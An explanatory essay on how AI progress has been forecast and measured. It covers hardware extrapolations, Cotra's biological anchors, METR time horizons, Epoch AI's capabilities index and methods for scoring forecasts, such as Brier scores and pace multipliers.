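Moravec and Kurzweil had a century of data behind their forecasts of computer speed, but much less evidence that a computer of that speed would be intelligent. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call this type of argument "Moore's law hence AI" and say it is weak because it overlooks the difference between grind and insight. Grind is progress that comes from money and steady work, which people forecast fairly well, while insight means new ideas, and nobody knows when those will come. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because no mathematician can say when it will be settled. A hardware forecast works only if AI needs nothing but grind, and most forecasters never argued that this was true.

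In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language, translate and interpret pictures. To do this, the engineers planned machines with many processors working in parallel, running at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences (single steps of deduction) per second. The United States and Britain were alarmed enough to start programmes of their own. When the project ended in 1992, Japan had spent more than $400 million. Its parallel machines had reached roughly the lower end of the speed target, but they could not hold a conversation or translate reliably, and the government offered the software free to anyone. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy special machines for reasoning.

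The project's designers were betting on a theory of intelligence as logical deduction from stored facts, as well as on faster hardware. Extra speed didn't make that theory work. The failure shows that fast computers are not enough with the wrong method, but it leaves open what they might do with a better one.

Moravec's expectations have held up much better since about 2020. Language models trained with more compute have become better at a wide range of tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the best-known forecast of this kind, concludes that the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from compute, together with better ways of using it. Once researchers had a general method of learning, much of the remaining work turned out to be laborious but routine.

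However, Moravec's number is the speed needed to run a mind, and training one has taken far more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. A computer with the speed of Moravec's brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 32 years to do that. Moravec did foresee that training would happen on more powerful machines. He described factory computers a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own, which would learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into cheaper machines. Training also needed an enormous amount of written text, which people supplied through the internet and which graphs of chip speeds don't show.

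### The record of ninety-five forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala examined how good such forecasts were as a group, using a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster had assigned a 50% probability. If a forecaster had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He used his own judgement to convert phrases such as "within thirty years".

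The forecasts often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important, with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala weren't surprised that the experts did badly, because expertise develops where people get quick feedback on their judgements, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received any.

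Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording whether a forecast relied on expert authority, meaning someone's judgement without further reasons. As a result, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that the finding was wrong, and Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, pointed out that Grace could catch the error only because the two had published their data.

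Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although some are very small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and doubtful entries, leaving 65 forecasts, and found the same split. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap may come more from who chooses the work than from what they learn doing it, since people who think AGI is close have more reason to study it. People who volunteer a forecast in public also tend to give dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

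The forecasts are also not independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. If many of the forecasters had read the same extrapolations, their agreement on a date is weak evidence for that date.

The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years is weak evidence that AI is always twenty years away, though it is often cited as proof. AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, but most of them were made within twenty years of one another, so they can't show much about whether the predicted date keeps moving back. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030, which is still in the future, so a forecast of "twenty years" made in 2010 may turn out to be about right, even though the same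 forecast would have been badly wrong in 1960.

Two analyses found evidence against the Maes–Garreau law, the popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly named the law in 2007 after two people who had influenced him. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts tested whether older forecasters predict a shorter wait, as the law implies they should because they have fewer years left. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

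### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful version of the argument from hardware. Her "biological anchors" model estimated the compute needed to train a system that could transform the economy, rather than the speed needed to run one. She didn't trust any single comparison with biology, so she took a weighted average of several. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied how far ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years. Another used the total computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution.

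On the supply side, she forecast how quickly "effective compute" would grow. This is the amount of calculation available for training, adjusted for improvements in software that get the same result with less of it:

yearly growth = growth in spending × growth in calculation per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The model gave a median date in the early 2050s. In 2022, Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040. A year later, Tom Davidson extended the model to account for AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

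By 2025 there were enough data to check the models' inputs. Astral Codex Ten relies on a review by John Crox, who compared both models with measurements from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for companies training models for longer. Their worst error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the predicted 3.6.

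A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². At a constant yearly growth factor g, crossing it takes

12 / log₁₀(g) years

which is 21.6 years for g = 3.6 and 11.7 years for g = 10.7. Counting from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly as it became a noticeable share of the economy. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the date came out as 2030.

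Cotra took her efficiency figure mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that recognise objects in photographs. It found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to make progress on a broad task than on a narrow test. Later research indicated that efficiency instead improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones where researchers have already found the best tricks. Even the study's rate would have been too slow, since in the simplified calculation it brings the date forward only to 2038.

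Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited the warning and argued that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He worried mainly about its reliance on Moore's law, which did little harm, but he also mentioned algorithmic efficiency. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

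Cotra's biological comparisons had surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, would hardly have changed the date. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the computation required, even large errors about evolution would have moved it only slightly, as with Moravec's estimate for the retina.

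Some readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected a less innocent cause. One argued that social pressure had favoured a respectable date, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic efficiency right, she might have adjusted something else to keep that date. Another answered that she had found only one usable study and so had little freedom to choose. The first replied that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so the model had clearly allowed an earlier date. Outsiders can't settle this. The corrected date of 2030 doesn't vindicate the method yet either, because it is still a forecast, and measurements of the inputs can't show whether the biological comparisons correctly estimate how much computation transformative AI would need.

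## Is AI improving faster than chips did?

On 9 February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations*, an essay on the economics of AI, that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". He said Moore's law had changed the world "at 2x every 18 months" and called AI's rate "unbelievably stronger".

Doubling every 18 months is a factor of 1.59 a year, compared with Altman's factor of 10. A price that falls tenfold a year halves every 3.6 months, five times as often as one that halves every 18 months. After three years, the AI would cost a thousandth as much and the chip a quarter as much. Moore's own figure for the doubling of transistor counts was 24 months, but 18 is a fair choice for comparing costs, because the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months.

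### The price of a given level of AI

Altman cited only two models as evidence. He wrote that the price per token fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI, whose launch prices are public, charges less for the tokens a customer sends than for those the model writes. The last column of the table gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability explained later.

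| Model | Launch | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 129 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 | 138 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | $0.10 | $0.40 | 131 |

GPT-4o was six times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and four times cheaper for output, far below Altman's figure of 150. He probably had GPT-4o mini in mind, a smaller model that came out two months later. It was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output, and 150 is halfway between.

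The corrected example supports him better than the one he gave, because GPT-4o mini scored almost exactly the same as the original GPT-4, so the comparison holds the level of AI constant. But a 150-fold fall in price over 16 months is a factor of about 43 a year, far more than the tenfold in his rule. A longer period gives a steadier figure. GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released 25 months after GPT-4, scored a little higher than GPT-4 at 1/300 of the input price and 1/150 of the output price, or 11 to 15 times cheaper each year. For this level of ability, his rule slightly understated the fall in price.

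Prices at other performance levels have fallen at very different rates. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest declines came in the final year of the data, so they may not last. More recently, the price per million output tokens fell from $60 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to $2 for GPT-5 mini, which has a higher index score, less than eight months later.

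Price per token is an imperfect measure of what AI costs. A company can sell below cost to win customers, or cut a generous profit margin. Reasoning models such as o1 and GPT-5 mini also write out long working before they answer, and the customer pays for every token of it, so the price per token can fall while the bill for a finished task falls more slowly or rises. But these distortions would have to be very large to bring even the slowest of Epoch AI's rates, ninefold a year, down to the transistor's 1.65-fold.

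### Compute and efficiency

The compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. If a chip's output grows in line with its transistor count, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, the remaining factor of 3.5 has to come from buying more chips and running them for longer.

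Epoch AI estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. This input had the largest error in Cotra's model. It is also the least certain of these rates, because nobody observes it directly. Researchers have to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer model, usually without running the older method.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines effective compute, the quantity that Cotra forecast, more exactly. Its growth between two models is how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the methods available when the earlier one appeared, given about three months to adapt. Fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. The review of Cotra's forecast arrived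 at 10.7-fold, which implies that compute itself grew about 3.6-fold if efficiency tripled.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Compute and efficiency are inputs. METR measures what models can do with them by the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate.

The method is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate instead. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

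chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. On the same curve, the horizon for 80% success is h / 4^(1/k), or a quarter of h if k is 1.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were new to each task, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. Someone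 who already knew the project would need less time.

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and found that the pace depends heavily on the starting date:

| Models released | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | × 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | × 6.9 |
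| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | × 17 |

On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file showed a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 by October 2026, although the file lacked many newer models.

### What the error bars mean

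METR estimated that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 lay between 170 and 729 minutes. It got this range by repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and fitting the curve again. The range covers the middle 95% of the results and shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks of this kind METR happened to choose.

The ranges widen as models improve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Although Cotra works at METR, she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and a model this capable fails very few of the tasks in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Since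 May 2026, METR has warned that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

These ranges don't account for every source of error. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same. The ranges also don't account for the larger possibility that tasks a computer can mark differ from the work people want done.

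The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. Every model attempts the same tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy, all the horizons rise together and the growth rate hardly changes. For the period since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, which is growth by a factor of 4.8 to 10.7 a year, compared with 1.4 a year for transistor counts.

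Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that it does. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take thirty, but difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through the easier range between GPT-4's release and early 2025, so METR's chart probably overstates progress in those two years, though it does not overstate later progress.

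METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

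### Epoch AI's combined index

A single benchmark is little use for comparing models once they get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining more than fifty benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best fit all the results. This puts models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

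According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 held the record in the summer of 2026 with 162.5, though its range of 159 to 166 overlapped almost completely with that of GPT-5.5 Pro. Globaia's chart of the index has since reached 174, but it puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so the two sets of scores don't quite match.

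Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures and comparing how well they predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines with a jump between them, one for non-reasoning models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether AI moved once to a faster pace or is still speeding up.

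The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies had not been training for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Progress on other kinds of tasks may have been slower.

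### Is the pace itself rising?

In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing some fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

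The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brought about as much progress as two had before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

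METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On their own, models still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

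Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The published scores can be read in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew the chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining points fitted a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

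Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same document. The two statements are compatible, but they give readers quite different impressions.

### The rates side by side

| Quantity | Period | Yearly factor | Time to double or halve |
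|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | | | |
| Transistors on new Intel processors | 1971–2000 | × 1.42 | 24 months |
| Speed on standard programs | Mid-1980s to 2004 | more than × 1.5 | under 21 months |
| Cost of a transistor | 38 years of data | ÷ 1.65 | 17 months |
| **AI** | | | |
| Price of a model at least as good as GPT-4 | 2023–2025 | ÷ 11 to 15 | 3.0 to 3.5 months |
| Compute used to train leading models | Recent years | × 5 | 5.2 months |
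| Efficiency of training methods | Recent years | × 3 | 7.6 months |
| METR time horizon, 50% success | 2019–2025 | × 3.6 | 6.5 months |
| METR time horizon, 50% success | From 2023 | × 6.9 | 4.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | From September 2024 | + 14 points | Not defined |

Every AI rate with a doubling time is faster than every chip rate, most by a wide margin. It is less clear whether the AI and chip rates measure the same kind of thing.

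### Does the comparison hold?

Transistors can be counted, and each one counts the same, but AI has no equivalent unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI has this property. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. In the table, for example, largely the same models have advanced in a straight line on Epoch AI's index since 2024 and exponentially on METR's chart. Neither shape is the true one, because each depends partly on the choice of scale.

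This objection seriously weakens the comparison between the time horizon and Moore's law, and it means the index can't have a doubling time. It matters much less for price comparisons. The claim that GPT-4's level of ability became 150 times cheaper requires only that the cheaper model be at least as good, and Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models. The chip figures have a similar weakness. Doubling the transistors never made a computer twice as useful, and a computer's measured speed depended on which programs engineers chose to run.

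Rankings can still mislead if the tests are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It converted the best index score of 1 September 2026 into a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

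Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from another scale and falls well into the range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. When he compared the same models on both sides, the gap shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a thirtyfold gap is too large for method alone to explain. METR's own experiments support this, since models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The fast rates in the table are for tidy tasks, and progress on ordinary work could be much slower.

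Spending is another reason for caution. Altman's first observation in the same essay was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal step in ability costs several times as much as the last, and steady progress depends on exponential growth in spending. So far the money has been available. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. No industry's revenue can grow that fast for as long as Moore's law has lasted, because it would soon exceed the size of the economy.

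Chips also needed growing investment, including the eighteenfold rise in researchers that Bloom and colleagues measured. A fairer test would measure how much more a company gets each year for a fixed budget. The efficiency of training methods comes closest to that. It improves threefold a year, still well above the transistor's 1.65-fold, even before counting the falling price of calculation.

Prices have not fallen for the best models. Eighteen days after Altman's essay, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, at two and a half times GPT-4's launch price. A customer who always wants the newest and strongest model may save nothing. This doesn't contradict Altman, who was describing the price of a given level of AI. Computer buyers had a similar experience, since top-of-the-range PCs stayed expensive for years while the performance of the previous ones became cheap.

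The hardest problem to answer is that the record is short. Prices for GPT-4's level of ability go back less than four years, while the transistor series covers 38. Under the simple version of Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecasting errors, the expected squared error for a forecast five years ahead is 3/1 × (5 + 25/4), or about 34, when it is based on four yearly changes, and 37/35 × (5 + 25/38), or about 6, when it is based on 38. The typical error is the square root of each, so the shorter record makes it about 2.4 times as large, even if AI prices vary no more from year to year than transistor prices did. They probably vary more, since in Farmer and Lafond's data the technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic.

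There is reason to expect the recent pace to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly because it had used so little of their compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. The post predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress there had not slowed by October 2026, and that help from AI may have replaced reinforcement learning as the cause of the speed-up.

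Processor improvement once accelerated by about as much as AI improvement has. Processor speed on standard programs rose by about 25% a year before the microprocessor and by more than 50% a year from the mid-1980s, which is 1.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. That faster pace lasted nearly twenty years before heat ended it, while AI's faster pace has lasted about two years so far.

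## How can a forecast about AI's speed be scored?

Measured rates like those in the last section can confirm or refute a forecast only if it is specific enough. In an invented example, a forecaster says in early 2023 that "AI will do most office work soon." At the end of 2026, AI does 60% of common office tasks acceptably in tests, but office workers hand over only 15% of their work to it. The forecaster and a critic can agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the forecast came true, because it lacks a date, a probability and a resolution criterion (a test, fixed in advance, that decides whether it came true).

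| What is missing | The forecaster's verdict | The critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Soon" meant within ten years, so it is too early to judge | Nearly four years have passed, so it failed |
| Resolution criterion | AI can do most of the tasks, so it came true | AI does 15% of the work, so it failed |
| Probability | It was only a likely outcome, so a miss proves little | It sounded certain, so a miss is a serious error |

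The dispute over the criterion is about whether to score AI's capabilities or its effects. A checkable forecast would be, "There is a 30% chance that by 31 December 2028 a named yearly survey will find AI doing more than half of office work, measured in hours." It should also name someone to decide the result if the survey stops or changes its questions.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, observed in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that confident people tend to avoid claims that could be proved wrong. He wrote that they will say AI can never reason, which nobody can refute, but not that it will never beat a person at the board game Go.

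### Deadlines and delays

The simplest way to score a forecast is to check whether the event happened by the deadline. Suppose that in January 2023 Anna predicts that AI will pass a certain professional exam by the end of 2025, and Ben predicts the same by the end of 2040. AI passes at the end of June 2026. By this score Anna is wrong and Ben is right, but if both dates were best guesses, Anna's was six months too early and Ben's was fourteen and a half years too late. Anyone who had planned around Ben's date would have been unprepared.

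Counting the months between forecast and event corrects this, but it can be unfair to Ben. He may have meant that the event would almost certainly happen by 2040, in which case he was right. A fair comparison needs the same kind of date from both forecasters, such as the year by which each thought the event had a 50% chance of happening.

The same delay is also a larger error in a short forecast than in a long one. Simon and Newell's 1957 chess prediction came true thirty years late. They had allowed ten years, so it took four times as long as they expected. If a predicted event still hasn't happened, the delay so far is only a minimum.

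### Scores for probabilities

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance expects it not to happen three times in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove them wrong. The usual score for such forecasts, which Glenn Brier proposed in a weather journal in 1950, is

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Anna gives an event an 80% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen, Anna scores 0.8² = 0.64 and Ben scores 0.3² = 0.09. If it does happen, Anna scores 0.04 and Ben scores 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many events.

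Squaring the error gives people a reason to state what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, their expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

A disagreement between two AI safety researchers shows why the probability matters. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records how likely they thought it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky said at least 16%, later fixed at 16%, and Paul Christiano said 8%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, lists this as a hit for Yudkowsky, although he had thought it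 would probably not happen. The Brier scores are 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, both much worse than the score for a forecast of 50%.

Christiano had worked out beforehand how much the result should change a reader's trust in each of them. Yudkowsky's probability for a gold medal was twice Christiano's, so a reader who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Without a gold medal, the same reader could have given Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). Christiano added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to change the weights very little.

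A Brier score also needs a suitable comparison. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reported that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, averaged 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But always answering 50% may be easy to beat. If only one in five of the events in a set happens, a person who answers 20% every time scores 0.16 without knowing anything else about the events.

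### The pace multiplier

Forecasts about speed often concern quantities, and for these the useful question is how fast reality moved compared with the forecast:

pace multiplier = actual progress / forecast progress

Suppose Anna expects a benchmark score to rise from 40% to 80% in two years, and it reaches 70%. The score rose 30 points instead of the 40 she expected, so the multiplier is 30/40 = 0.75, meaning progress went at three-quarters of the speed she forecast.

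For a quantity that grows exponentially, it makes more sense to count doublings. If Anna expects a time horizon to grow from 1 hour to 16 hours, she expects four doublings. If it reaches only 8 hours, it has doubled three times, and her multiplier is again 0.75. Measuring the growth in hours instead would give 7/15, or 0.47. Ben expected only one doubling, so his multiplier is 3. Anna overestimated the pace by a factor of 1.33, a smaller error than Ben's, who underestimated it by a factor of 3.

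The score also depends on how the multipliers are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a self-assessment by the AI 2027 forecasters, estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their detailed scenario of AI's near future, averaging within each subject first. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute. The same forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave 70% to 90%, depending on the method.

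### Ranges and overconfidence

Forecasters can also give a 90% interval, a range that they are 90% sure will contain the true figure. If Anna gives twenty such intervals and is well calibrated, about eighteen will contain the true figure. If only eleven do, her intervals were too narrow and she was overconfident.

In November 2024 Carlini asked his readers roughly thirty questions about the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers gave the probability of an event for half of the questions and a 90% interval for the other half. A few months later it was too early to know which answers were right, but Carlini (2025) could already see that many had to be wrong. For one question, readers estimated what share of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would beat. Their intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of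 them.

For example, if five readers answer "40% to 70%" and five others answer "90% to 99%", at least five of the ten will be wrong whatever the result, when only about one should be. Any of them could have guaranteed being right by answering "0% to 100%".

Carlini concluded that almost all his readers seemed overconfident, both those who expected AGI to take all the jobs and those who considered AI a passing fad. Some were 90% sure that AI would beat fewer than half of the contestants, though Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 model could probably do better than that when he asked the question. Many gave intervals for unemployment that excluded 4%, roughly the American rate at the time, and so nearly ruled out little change.

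Asking for intervals may have made Carlini's readers look more overconfident. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author point out that people who rate their confidence in their answers to easy test questions are often too cautious, whereas studies that ask for intervals almost never find such caution. They suggest that people give narrow intervals because they want to be informative, and "0% to 100%" is true but useless. Carlini's readers may therefore have been less certain than their intervals imply, but anyone who relied on those intervals would still be surprised far more often than one time in ten.

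### Which forecasts get counted

Even a perfect scoring method gives the wrong impression of a group if someone has picked out its most striking forecasts. Suppose a group of experts makes 100 forecasts, 20 bold and 80 cautious. Four of the bold ones and 60 of the cautious ones come true, so the group is right 64% of the time. Journalists report ten of the bold forecasts and four of the cautious ones, and these come true at the same rates, two of the ten and three of the four. A reader who checks all the published forecasts finds only 5 out of 14, or 36%, correct. A list of only famous failures is even less useful, because it leaves out how many forecasts the group made.

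Similar filters affect published dates for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. It also suggests that someone describing the world of 2050 will mention human-level AI only if they expect it by then, so later dates go unrecorded. These effects probably explain why public forecasts give earlier dates than surveys, which also reach people who would not have volunteered a forecast.

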